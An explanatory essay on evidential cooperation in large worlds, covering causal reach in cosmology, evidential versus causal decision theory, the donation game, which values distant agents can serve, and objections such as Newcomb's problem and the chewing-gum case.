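# Acausal cooperation on behalf of values about places beyond causal reach

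## How a choice here could bear on places it cannot affect

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given aims and beliefs should choose. It concerns agents who care about what happens everywhere, including in regions of the universe they can never affect. On this proposal, such an agent should do things here that agents in those regions would value, because choosing to help them is evidence that similar reasoners there make the matching choice. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, set out the idea at length under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. The paper uses "multiverse" loosely, for any physical theory on which the world is large enough to hold a great many agents, including one with a single infinite universe.

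If the proposal is sound, people have a reason to serve aims they do not share, even if nobody ever meets them or returns the favor.

### Causal reach

An agent's causal reach is everything its actions can physically affect, now or later. Nothing travels faster than light, so for someone on Earth the limit is the furthest place that light sent today could ever reach. In the standard cosmological model, this limit exists because the expansion of space is speeding up. If a galaxy is far enough away, the space between it and the light stretches too fast for the light ever to arrive.

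Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls the sphere inside it the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe is much larger, 46.4 billion light years in radius, because the oldest light now arriving set out when everything was closer together. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are within our reach, and about three more move out of reach every year. Cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to be much the same further out. The whole universe may be infinite, and Ord writes that if it is finite, the evidence strongly suggests it is far bigger than any of these spheres. The exception would be what *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* calls a "small universe", in which astronomers could already see everything there is, including our own galaxy at earlier times.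 Some theories add other "bubble" universes. According to *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016), no observation could ever test for these unless one had collided with ours.

The figure of 16.5 billion light years assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, which is less certain than it was. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (Capozziello, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reviews data from a large galaxy survey and finds a moderate statistical preference for dark energy that changes over time. The preference disappears when a group of nearby supernovae is left out, and the paper concludes that the data do not yet challenge the standard model. More recently, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes the final results of a 20-year survey as not quite fitting that model, and Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading*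 (2026) mentions a remote possibility that the expansion eventually reverses. The limit on causal reach depends on whether the acceleration lasts. If it does, even in a weaker form, only a finite number of galaxies can ever be affected. If the universe keeps expanding without accelerating, Ord notes, there is no such finite limit, though a civilisation spreading outwards would eventually run into others doing the same.

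A universe-wide value counts outcomes wherever they occur. Someone who thinks suffering is bad, for example, has no obvious ground for thinking it less bad 100 billion light years away. Most of what matters to that person may therefore lie beyond the reach of settlement, persuasion and trade, however much wealth is available. A civilisation's ships cannot outrun light, and at a tenth of light speed they would reach only a thousandth of the matter in the affectable universe. Messages sent to persuade others cannot go beyond the affectable universe either. Trade has a shorter range because a trader needs a reply. Ord puts the furthest point from which a signal could return at about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, and the sphere within that distance contains only some 2 billion galaxies.

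### The dilemma against a copy

People can learn some facts about distant places without receiving any signal from them. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his columns for *Scientific American*, gives the example of two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who each divide 507 by 13. The one who gets 39 can be confident that the other does too. Neither child has affected the other, but they are doing the same calculation, and arithmetic is the same in both places. In a June 1983 column, Hofstadter argued that choices can also be informative in this way when people reach them by reasoning.

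Whether that kind of information should guide a choice depends on one's decision theory. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should judge an act only by what it causes, so anything the act reveals about events it does not cause is no reason for or against it. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should judge an act by the outcomes to expect given that one performs it. If performing the act should make one more confident that something good happens far away, that counts in the act's favour, whether or not the act helps cause it.

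In everyday choices the two views nearly always agree, because an act is usually evidence only for what it causes. They disagree in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. In the ordinary dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. With Hofstadter's payoffs, both get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does, with $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects.

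Suppose now that the other player is an atom-for-atom copy of you, sitting in an identical room, and that both of you decide deterministically. You will make the same choice, so you will either get $3 each or $1 each, and neither of you can get $5. Under EDT you should cooperate, because you should expect $3 if you do and $1 if you don't. Under CDT you should still defect, because your choice has no causal effect on your copy's, and you get more money by defecting whatever your copy does. Philosophers have argued for decades over which answer is right.

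Nobody expects to meet an exact copy, but the reasoning also applies to near copies. Oesterheld imagines two who differ only in that one is better at basketball, or read the rules of the game in Arial when the other read them in Times New Roman. These differences do not affect how either player thinks about the problem, so the two will very probably still choose alike. Correlation here means how much one agent's choice should change one's estimate of the probability that another chooses likewise. It weakens as the differences grow, but it may stay well above zero for agents who are far from being copies. An agent whose choice is informative in this way has evidential influence, which is the difference that its own choice makes to what it should expect distant agents to do. The word "influence" is a little misleading, since the choice has no causal effect on those agents.

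### The donation game

Hofstadter tried the idea out on twenty friends. He sent each a letter asking for a single choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as that person's move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter reasoned that if the problem has a rational answer, all twenty rational players will find it, so they will all play C or all play D. Since each prefers $57 to $19, he concluded that the rational answer is C. He called reasoners superrational if they take into account that the others are reasoning in the same way, and "superrationality" has since become the usual word for cooperating on these grounds.

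Hofstadter used an example to answer the objection that this sounds like telepathy. In his example, sealed envelopes hold other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You have written 49, notice your mistake, and change it to 39. Your correction doesn't change the answers in the envelopes, but it gives you a better idea of what they are.

The friends were not persuaded. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. Hofstadter thought even some of the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. Being clever and facing the same letter did not lead all twenty people to the same answer, though Hofstadter later wished the letter had stressed how rational everyone was.

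Oesterheld uses a simpler version, the donation game. Twenty players again cannot communicate, and each cares only about their own bank balance. A player who sends in C gives every other player $2, while one who sends in D gets $5. The organiser tells all the players that they think in similar ways about problems like this one.

| What the players do | What you receive |
|---|---|
| Everyone defects | $5 |
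| Everyone cooperates | 19 × $2 = $38 |
| You defect, the other nineteen cooperate | $38 + $5 = $43 |
| You cooperate, the other nineteen defect | $0 |

As in the two-player dilemma, defecting always adds to your own balance, and yet everyone does far better if all cooperate than if all defect. How similar do the players have to be before cooperating is worth it? Let *p* be the probability that any one of the others cooperates, given that you cooperate, and let *q* be the same probability given that you defect. You can then expect 38*p* dollars from cooperating and 38*q* + 5 dollars from defecting. Cooperating comes out ahead when

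38*p* > 38*q* + 5, that is, when *p* − *q* > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

So your cooperation has to raise each other player's chance of cooperating by more than about 13 percentage points. If it raises the chance from 40% to 60%, you should expect $22.80 from cooperating and $20.20 from defecting. If it raises the chance only from 45% to 55%, you should expect $20.90 from cooperating and $22.10 from defecting. A causal decision theorist would use the same probability whether you cooperate or defect, because your choice has no causal effect on the other players, and would conclude that defecting is always better by $5.

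The threshold doesn't depend on how many of the others you already expected to cooperate, though it would with Hofstadter's original payoffs, where a defector gains more against a cooperator than against another defector. It does depend on the size of the group. Cooperating means giving up $5, and each other cooperator sends you $2, so your cooperating has to raise the number of others you expect to cooperate by two and a half. Among nineteen others, that takes a fairly strong correlation. Among a thousand, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point in each one's probability of cooperating is enough, and among a million the necessary correlation is tiny. This is the main attraction of applying the idea to a very large universe, but it requires each cooperator's gift to reach every other player, and a real act of help may benefit far fewer.

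### From the game to distant civilisations

Much of this argument was published before anyone applied it to cosmology. Oesterheld traces its basic form to papers by Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981, and names Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) as the fullest earlier treatment. Drescher was writing about people on Earth, where Oesterheld thinks the argument is usually weak. We tend to know a lot about how our neighbours behave, so our own choice adds little evidence. We have no such knowledge of civilisations beyond causal reach, so our own choice may be among the better evidence we have of what they do.

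Oesterheld noticed that agents scattered across a large universe may already be playing something like the donation game. Some of their decisions correlate, though none of them can causally affect what the others decide. They want different things, much as the players want money in different accounts. Sometimes one of them can do a lot for another's values while sacrificing little by its own.

People can benefit an agent they can never reach if she cares about what happens where they are. For example, if she values art wherever it exists, more art on Earth makes the world better by her standards, even though she will never hear of it.

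Oesterheld's main example has two characters. One cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives in a place where hardly any is left. He can work to reduce what remains, which would be worth 1 unit to him and to others who share his aim. Or he can help create a flourishing society whose members live happily, make interesting art and do science. That would be worth nothing to him but 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Without cooperation, he would choose to reduce the remaining suffering.

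Suppose an agent who cares mainly about reducing suffering lives in a world with little of it left. He can either reduce what remains or help to build a flourishing society. Another agent, beyond his causal reach, cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world already contains most of what could interest her, but it also contains a great deal of unaddressed misery, from wars and loneliness to blood sports and the lives of wild animals. She could relieve much of it while giving up very little. Her choice is similar to his, so if she reasons about such choices as he does, his decision is evidence about hers. If he helps to build the flourishing society instead of removing the last bit of suffering, he has more reason to think that she is relieving misery rather than adding one more curiosity to her world.

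The calculation is simple if these two are the only agents. Suppose her help would be worth 100 times as much to him as the work he would give up to help her. Helping her is then worthwhile for him if it raises the probability that she helps him by more than one percentage point. The 100-to-1 ratio is an assumption, and a generous one. Her help could be worth more to him than his own work because of diminishing returns. Each has nearly run out of easy ways to serve their own values locally, but has not yet used any of the easy ways to serve the other's.

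### How ECL differs from acausal trade

ECL is easy to confuse with acausal trade, which mostly comes up in discussions of superintelligent AI. Both involve cooperation without contact, but in acausal trade each party has a detailed model of the other, perhaps its source code, and adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. The reasoning can become circular, because the first party must work out what the second will do, which depends on what the first will do. Oesterheld cites a 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues in which programs that can read one another's code can sometimes escape this circularity and cooperate. Such traders can check on a particular partner before committing themselves.

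In ECL, an agent uses its own reasoning as a sample of how similar agents reason, so nobody simulates or checks anyone, and the agent does not need to know who its partners are. Oesterheld describes superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents know already implies the correlation, so they can skip the modelling. Present-day humans can therefore take part, since they can think about a decision problem even though they cannot simulate an alien civilisation. However, the agent gets no assurance about any particular partner and has to rely entirely on its estimate of the correlation. There is also no bargain between two parties, because the agents whose values one helps need not be the ones who help in turn, so long as enough correlated agents somewhere can do so.

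### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case for ECL has seven premises.

1. The agent has a universe-wide value, and agents beyond its causal reach are able to serve that value where they are.
2. What a choice indicates about distant agents' choices is a reason for or against it, even though it does not cause them.
3. Beyond causal reach there are a great many agents who reason in similar ways and face similar choices.
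4. Some of these agents hold different values, and the agent's own decision to help others makes it more probable that they decide likewise.
5. The help that the agent can therefore expect is worth more to it than what it gives up, counting also what like-minded agents elsewhere give up when they make the same decision.
6. Agents with unequal resources and opportunities can arrive, without communicating, at terms that leave each of them better off.
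7. The agent knows enough about distant values to find something it can do for them.

Therefore the agent has a reason to help, within its own causal reach, the values of correlated agents beyond it.

The premises concern different subjects, so good evidence for one gives little support to the others. A convinced causal decision theorist would have no reason to cooperate with agents beyond causal reach, even in an infinite universe full of them. A convinced evidential decision theorist would gain little if only near-copies made correlated choices, since near-copies mostly want the same things and would pursue them anyway. Someone who cares only about what happens within causal reach would not count anything beyond it as a gain, however strong the correlations.

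## Checking whether a value can be served from a distance

Help from distant agents is worth something to a person only if it can serve their values. ECL therefore depends on both the agent's own values and the values of the agents it might help.

### Universe-wide and widely shared values

The word "universalist" can mean that a value is universe-wide, counting outcomes everywhere, or that a great many agents hold it. Oesterheld uses it in the second sense. Finnveden notes in *Implications of ECL* that widely held values need not be universe-wide. Nearly every animal wants to stay alive, but each wants this for itself. Conversely, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, has a universe-wide value that hardly any other agent shares.

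Some values look more widely shared than they are. Many people value loyalty and respect for authority, but as Oesterheld points out, they attach these values to different groups and leaders. An alien who values loyalty to her own rulers gains nothing when humans become more loyal to theirs. Exceptions include a conservative who thinks that all children, even extraterrestrial ones, should obey their parents.

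ECL gives someone a reason to act only if that person's value is universe-wide. It doesn't have to be widely shared, but one act of help can do more good when many cooperators share the value, because the act benefits all of them at once.

You can also count distant outcomes without giving them much weight, so Finnveden uses a demanding definition. Your values are universe-wide if a large enough impact beyond your causal reach would dominate how you compare your available actions. The definition is hypothetical, so you can meet it without believing you have any such impact.

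Suppose a woman dislikes distant suffering, but everything beyond her causal reach can matter to her by at most 10 units in total. If helping distant values would mean losing 12 units at home, she should refuse, however many agents would make the matching choice. ECL usually offers a slight influence on each of a vast number of agents, so it appeals most to people for whom large numbers can outweigh a local loss. Whether it is worthwhile for someone with a cap like hers depends on how high the cap is.

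### What else cooperation requires

Oesterheld lists five conditions that a cooperator's values must meet. One is that the cooperator cares about the state of the world, and not just about its own experiences or conduct. If a man's whole morality is that he himself must never lie, distant agents can do nothing for him, because he gains nothing when other people tell the truth. They can help if he also wants there to be fewer lies in general.

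Caring about consequences to some extent is enough to meet this condition, even if rules sometimes override that concern. Oesterheld concludes that most people do care to this extent, citing a 2014 survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers. In that survey, 23.6% called themselves consequentialists and 44.1% favoured theories centred on duties or virtues, but 68.2% would pull a switch that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and only 7.6% would not. Oesterheld's conclusion doesn't show that many people would meet Finnveden's definition.

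Cooperators also have to care about what happens in regions other than their own. Nothing we do on Earth can benefit an agent who is indifferent to what happens here, so the agents we help must care about our region. In return, we hope that other agents will do something for our values where they are, so we must care about their regions.

The agents we help can be different from the ones who help us. Oesterheld illustrates this with Luca, who cares about conscious experience and thinks that computation alone cannot produce it. Luca believes that some universes are purely computational, and that their inhabitants can reason about decisions much as he does without feeling anything. Nothing they do there matters to him. But they may care about what happens in his universe, and he has found easy ways to serve their values. Oesterheld argues that he should do so, because his choice is evidence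 about what other agents do, including some whom he cannot help but who can help him. If he helped only those who could help him, he should expect others to exclude him on similar grounds.

For the same reason, we may have grounds to help agents who don't know that regions like ours exist. They cannot try to help us, but there may be other agents who know about regions like ours while we don't know that regions like theirs exist.

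Cooperation also requires that others can work out what a cooperator values in enough detail to act on it. Oesterheld discusses a worry raised by Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one small part could spoil the result. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind with almost all our values but not our boredom with repetition might fill the future with a single excellent experience, replayed forever. If alien values are also fragile, well-meant help may be worthless to the aliens.

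Oesterheld thinks this overstates the danger. The repetitive future would be dull, but he would much prefer it to one full of suffering. An agent practising ECL also doesn't have to satisfy one particular species. If the values of evolved agents lie close together, an attempt that misses one group will probably benefit another with slightly different values. But if they form small clusters that are far apart, a near miss may benefit nobody. Oesterheld maps both possibilities but says the positions on his maps have no factual basis, so this condition remains uncertain.

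We may know exactly what someone wants and still be unable to provide it. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, an intelligent species in a distant part of the multiverse who think a lot about acausal cooperation. They care only about Namuhs. Their bodies need slightly different laws of physics, so no Namuh could exist here, and they don't care about simulated ones. Although they reason as ECL requires, nothing we could do would matter to them. Most real favouritism towards one's own species is much less strict. If the Namuhs cared about all conscious beings but had a high standard for consciousness, humans might meet it, and we could then serve the Namuhs' values by treating one another well.

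A second imaginary civilisation consists of mathematicians who want new and interesting mathematical knowledge to exist somewhere. They care about what happens here, since a theorem discovered on Earth would count. But they are the best mathematicians anywhere, so they will probably find almost anything we could find. We also don't know what they have already proved, and a second proof of the same result is worth nothing to them.

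The last condition is that helping one another leaves everyone better off than if each had pursued only its own aims. No agent can meet this condition alone, because it depends on how the values and resources of all the agents combine. For example, a queen wants as many paperclips as possible, and a king in another universe wants as many staples as possible. Each has a hundred tons of steel. They know each other's aims, care about each other's universes and use the same decision algorithm, but any steel the queen makes into staples can't be made into paperclips. If they each use half their steel for the other, the two universes together contain the same number of paperclips and staples as if they hadn't cooperated.

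Dividing their steel between the two products can even leave both monarchs worse off. In Oesterheld's second version, each monarch becomes more efficient at making a product the more of it they make. Suppose, for instance, that output is the square of the tons of steel used. The queen can make 100² = 10,000 paperclips on her own. If both monarchs divide their steel equally between paperclips and staples, they make only 50² + 50² = 5,000 paperclips in total, and the same number of staples.

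Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some aims better than others and many aims are compatible. For example, a society can be both happy and virtuous, although one piece of steel can't be both a paperclip and a staple.

### Values that add up across regions

Some values are easier to serve without communication than others. Suppose there are *n* agents, each in its own region, and that *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ are their actions. Oesterheld calls agent *i*'s utility function additive if it has the form

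*u*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *u*ᵢ₁(*a*₁) + *u*ᵢ₂(*a*₂) + … + *u*ᵢₙ(*a*ₙ).

Here *u*ᵢⱼ(*a*ⱼ) is the value to agent *i* of what agent *j* does in its own region. For example, someone who wants to minimise total suffering has an additive value. Preventing a million hours of suffering here is worth the same to that person whatever anyone does elsewhere.

This remains true when you try to serve many agents at once. One way to do so is to maximise a compromise utility function, which is a weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. If each of those is additive, you can group the terms by region. The part that depends on your action *a*ⱼ is then

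λ₁*u*₁ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + λ₂*u*₂ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + … + λₙ*u*ₙⱼ(*a*ⱼ),

where the λs are the weights. You can maximise this without knowing what any of the others are doing. On Earth, additivity would often be a poor assumption, because people's actions interact. It is more natural for regions with no causal contact, but a value itself can still link them.

One kind of value is satisfied if something exists at least once. Oesterheld's example is a wish for at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was open when he wrote. If someone elsewhere has a proof, yours adds nothing by the standard of this value. Civilisations might all leave the work to others, so that nobody does it, or they might all do it and waste most of their effort.

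Oesterheld suggests that each agent attempt problems like this with some small probability. Suppose there are a million civilisations and every attempt succeeds. If each tries with a probability of five in a million, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%, and only five try on average. But nobody knows how many civilisations there are. If there are vastly more than a million, someone has probably produced the proof already, and we have nothing left to contribute. Values of this kind are therefore harder to serve in a very large universe, even though that size is what makes ECL attractive.

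Valuing diversity can raise the same difficulty. A new species or style of music adds to the variety in the universe only if nothing like it exists elsewhere, and we have no way to check. The difficulty goes away if the agent wants each planet to be diverse and adds up the results, because we can observe how diverse our own planet is.

Average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, isn't additive either. Creating a person with a fairly good life raises the average if most lives elsewhere are worse and lowers it if most are better.

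Oesterheld suspects that most people who care about distant regions have mostly additive values. He still advises against ignoring those whose values are not mostly additive, since ignoring them would be evidence that other agents ignore us for reasons of their own.

### Average views in a large world

Average views may cause less trouble than this suggests. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) proves that many non-additive views rank options almost as additive views do when the background population, meaning the lives that are the same whichever option one chooses, is large enough.

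For average utilitarianism the reason is simple arithmetic. Let the background consist of *N* individuals with average welfare *c*, and suppose that you add *m* people whose welfare totals *T*. The average then changes by

(*Nc* + *T*)/(*N* + *m*) − *c* = (*T* − *mc*)/(*N* + *m*).

If *N* is far larger than *m*, the denominator is close to *N* whatever you do. The best option is therefore the one with the highest *T* − *mc*, the sum of the amounts by which each added person's welfare exceeds *c*. This is critical-level utilitarianism, an additive view, with the background average as its critical level.

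In an example from the paper, ten billion people all have welfare 1. You can either raise them all to 2 or add new people with welfare 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers to raise the existing people, however many new ones you could add. Now suppose you could add 100 billion people, and there is also a background population with average welfare zero. According to the theorem, the preference reverses once that background population exceeds about 4.3 billion.

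The result requires finite populations, and how large the background population must be depends on the options. Its average welfare must also stay fixed as it grows. For views that care about inequality, its whole distribution of welfare must stay fixed. Several of these egalitarian views then come to agree with prioritarianism, an additive view on which benefits matter more when they go to the worse off.

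Not every view becomes additive when the background population is large. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks lives from worst off to best off and gives each life a constant fraction of the weight of the one before. With a large background population, it comes to give absolute priority to the worse off. If enough slightly better lives already exist, adding one excellent life can then count as a loss that no number of even better lives could make up for. Tarsney and Thomas say this result "seems crazy". Their theorems also don't cover a value that requires something to exist at least once.

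Fewer than ten billion humans are alive today, while Tarsney and Thomas estimate conservatively that the background population includes at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals that have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) calculated how much the risk of losing a future population of 10¹⁷ would have to fall to justify lowering the present generation's average welfare from 1.5 to 1. With no background population, an average utilitarian would require a fall of about one in four. With a background of 10¹³, the required fall is about one in 8,000, and with 10²⁰ it is about one in 40 million, almost exactly what critical-level utilitarianism requires. These figures assume an average welfare of 2 for the future population and 0 for the background, and a 50% chance that the future population will exist if the present generation makes no sacrifice.

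Applying the result to ECL takes a further assumption. According to a footnote in the 2022 version, the argument assumes CDT, under which everything beyond causal reach is background, and other decision theories are left to future work. Under EDT, your choice changes what you should expect some distant agents to do, so the lives they affect are not background. A larger universe doesn't solve this, because it contains more correlated agents as well as more bystanders. Average utilitarianism should still behave almost additively if correlated choices alter only a small share of all lives. That share may well be small, given how many animals live and die unaffected by any such choice, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

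Anyone hoping to please distant average utilitarians would also need a rough estimate of *c*. Tarsney and Thomas think it is probably near zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if the background is mostly small, short-lived animals. If it is mostly advanced civilisations, they think *c* could be very high or very low. Adding people with modestly good lives could therefore be good or bad by these agents' standards. Improving lives that will exist anyway is safer, because it raises the average either way.

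### Concern that fades with distance

Some people may want to ignore whatever they cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas discuss this as a way for average utilitarians to avoid their result. An agent taking this approach applies its values only to lives in its own causal future, so ECL would have nothing to offer it.

Tarsney and Thomas object that this restriction abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who both accept it can work against each other. Alice must choose between creating someone with welfare 0 who will die before Bob's turn to choose, and someone with welfare −1 who will live past it. Bob will then create either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6. If Alice chooses the person at 0, Bob will ignore that life and create one person at 6, because 6 is a higher average than 5. The average for Alice is then 3. If she chooses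 the person at −1, Bob must count that life, so he gets a higher average by creating three people at 5, and the average is 3.5. Alice therefore chooses the worse life to influence Bob, though both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5. This problem arises from combining the restriction with an average view, and someone who instead adds up welfare within their causal future doesn't face it.

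Concern may also fade gradually with distance. Suppose yours halves with every 10 billion light years, and that lives are spread evenly through an infinite universe. Each distant life counts for less, but there are more of them the further out you go. About 89% of your total concern would still lie beyond the 16.5 billion light years that our actions can reach. If your concern halved with every billion light years, less than 0.1% would. In both cases the total is finite, so agents far enough away add almost nothing. If the nearest agents who reason as you do are a trillion light years away, then at either rate ECL gives you practically no reason to act.

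It is hard to tell whether people's concern behaves like this. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, yet give little to charity and prefer local causes when they do. This suggests that they care more about people nearby, but only covers distances on Earth, which are at most about 20,000 kilometres. Someone might care much more about neighbours than about strangers and still care equally about all strangers, wherever they are. Concern that drops at first and then levels off can meet Finnveden's definition, because enough distant strangers would outweigh the neighbours.

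Distance can also change what people want. Oesterheld expects that many supporters of legal cannabis would be uncomfortable if their own daughter smoked it regularly. Agents beyond causal reach can affect only things far away from us, so our preferences about distant societies are the ones that matter for ECL. Likewise, we should consider what those agents want for societies like ours, and can ignore what they want for their own friends and families.

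Most people are partly selfish too. Finnveden thinks it is more realistic to treat universe-wide concern as one component of a person's values, and he says his advice applies to that component. He doesn't expect ECL to make people much less selfish. He says that learning how large the future could be has already moved him about as far towards altruism as abstract arguments about high stakes can. For someone with mixed values, ECL could change how to spend the money and time already set aside for universe-wide aims, even if it left the amount unchanged. Finnveden leaves open whether having mixed values makes it harder to influence agents whose values are entirely universe-wide.

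## Deciding whether evidence about distant choices is a reason to act

A person may have a universe-wide value that distant agents can serve and still have no reason to practise ECL. Her choice may be evidence about what those agents do, but whether that evidence gives her a reason to choose one act over another depends on the decision theory. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) it does, and under causal decision theory (CDT) it does not. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still counts these as the two most influential decision theories.

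### The two formulas applied to one choice

Under both theories you should choose the act with the highest expected value. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. The theories differ only in which probability you use. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, give the two sums for an act *A* with possible outcomes *O*₁, …, *O*ₙ:

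EDT: *P*(*O*₁ | *A*)*V*(*O*₁) + … + *P*(*O*ₙ | *A*)*V*(*O*ₙ)

CDT: *P*(*A* ⇒ *O*₁)*V*(*O*₁) + … + *P*(*A* ⇒ *O*ₙ)*V*(*O*ₙ)

*V* is the value of an outcome. *P*(*O* | *A*) is the probability of outcome *O* given that you perform act *A*, and *P*(*A* ⇒ *O*) is the probability that *O* would come about if you performed *A*.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2023) separates what your act can causally affect from what it can't. Let *K* be one way the things you can't affect might be. EDT uses the probability *P*(*K* | *A*), which may change with the act *A* you are considering. CDT uses *P*(*K*), which is the same for every act. *K* always includes what agents beyond your causal reach do.

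In Oesterheld's example, the man who cares only about suffering gives up 1 unit if he helps build the flourishing society, and would gain 100 units if the distant art lover relieved the misery in her world. Suppose the probability that she does so is 30% given that he helps and 25% given that he doesn't. While he is still undecided, he puts the probability at 27%.

| | He helps | He serves his own aim |
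|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 0.25 × 100 + 1 = 26 |
| CDT | 0.27 × 100 = 27 | 0.27 × 100 + 1 = 28 |

Under EDT, helping is better by 4 units. Under CDT, it is worse by 1 unit, the amount he gives up by helping. The art lover's contribution is the same in both CDT sums, so it cancels out. It would still cancel out if her help were worth a million units, or if there were a trillion art lovers.

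### Acting to receive good news

The causalist's reasoning is hard to dismiss. The art lover either relieves the misery in her world or she doesn't, and nothing the man does affects which. If she does, he gets 101 units by serving his own aim and 100 by helping her. If she doesn't, he gets 1 unit by serving his own aim and nothing by helping her. Suppose he has a friend who shares his values and can see both worlds. Whatever the friend saw, she would tell him to remove the last of the suffering. He already knows this, so it seems strange for him to do the opposite just because he can't hear her.

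David Lewis, a philosopher who defended CDT, charged in 1981 that evidentialists are managing the news. They choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had done, even when it does nothing to bring about the good outcome it is evidence for. By helping, the man gains a reason to be more hopeful about the art lover's world, but that world contains just as much misery as it would have if he hadn't helped.

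An evidentialist would reply that the man shouldn't hold the art lover's choice fixed while he compares his options, because he doesn't know what she will choose and believes her choice is correlated with his. To estimate how well things will go if he helps, he should look only at the possible worlds in which he helps. She relieves misery in a larger share of those than of the worlds in which he doesn't. The friend's advice rests on information the man doesn't have, and if he follows it, he should think she is less likely to help.

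Philosophers usually debate this question using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. Under CDT you should take both, because the $1 million is either already there or not, and taking both gets you an extra $1,000 in either case. Under EDT you should take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find $1 million in it.

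Evidentialists ask causalists why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. Causalists usually answer that they had worse opportunities, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem left their opaque box empty and the $1,000 was the most they could get. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) adds that for almost any two decision theories, someone can construct a case in which one does better on average than the other. It describes a case with several choices over time in which evidentialists predictably end up with less.

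Very little correlation is needed for the two theories to disagree. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* follows Lewis in turning Newcomb's problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner gets $1 million if the other stays silent, plus $1,000 for informing on the other. If *c* is the probability that the two make the same choice, silence is better under EDT when

1,000,000*c* > 1,000*c* + 1,001,000(1 − *c*), that is, when *c* > 0.5005.

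So it is enough that the prisoners are very slightly more likely to choose alike than differently.

The argument from riches is weaker for ECL than for Newcomb's problem in one respect. We can imagine watching hundreds of people choose between the boxes and counting their winnings, but nobody can ever compare how well different agents' values have fared across regions that have no contact with one another. For ECL, the argument therefore has to rest on the outcomes we should expect, which depend on the correlations.

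Isaacs and Levinstein believe that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong case to prove it. They argue that taking one box can't in itself be a sign of managing the news, because some theories under which news has no value for its own sake also favour it. In their alternative case, John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Over two rounds, a light in his cell flashes green for heads or red for tails, with 90% reliability. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later flash is red too, however the coin landed. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

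John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he has already rigged, so red is weaker evidence of tails and his confidence should be between 50% and 90%. Under EDT he should therefore pay, even though the coin has already landed and his dollar only makes the light less informative.

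The argument depends on a disputed view about how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one rival view, paying would bring him no good news. Even if the case is a good objection to EDT, it may not be one to ECL. How the coin landed has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning, whereas the art lover's decision comes from reasoning much like the man's own. A theory could treat a connection as a reason to act only when it comes from similar reasoning.

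### The chewing-gum case

An older objection to EDT concerns acts that are symptoms of something bad without causing it. Philosophers call these medical Newcomb problems. Oesterheld discusses one devised by Yudkowsky, in which a study finds that about 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with about 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and reports these death rates:

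| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

A gene makes people vulnerable to abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death whether or not a person has the gene. Laboratory tests suggest this is because saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that cause the abscesses.

This could produce the first study's result if, for example, 95% of chewers but only 5% of non-chewers carry the gene. The overall death rate would then be about 85% among chewers (0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%) and about 15% among non-chewers (0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%). Someone who put these overall rates into the EDT formula would give up gum to avoid learning that they probably had the gene. This would be a mistake, because chewing gum doesn't change whether they have the gene, and it would help them either way. If ECL relies on the same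 kind of reasoning, it may be a mistake as well.

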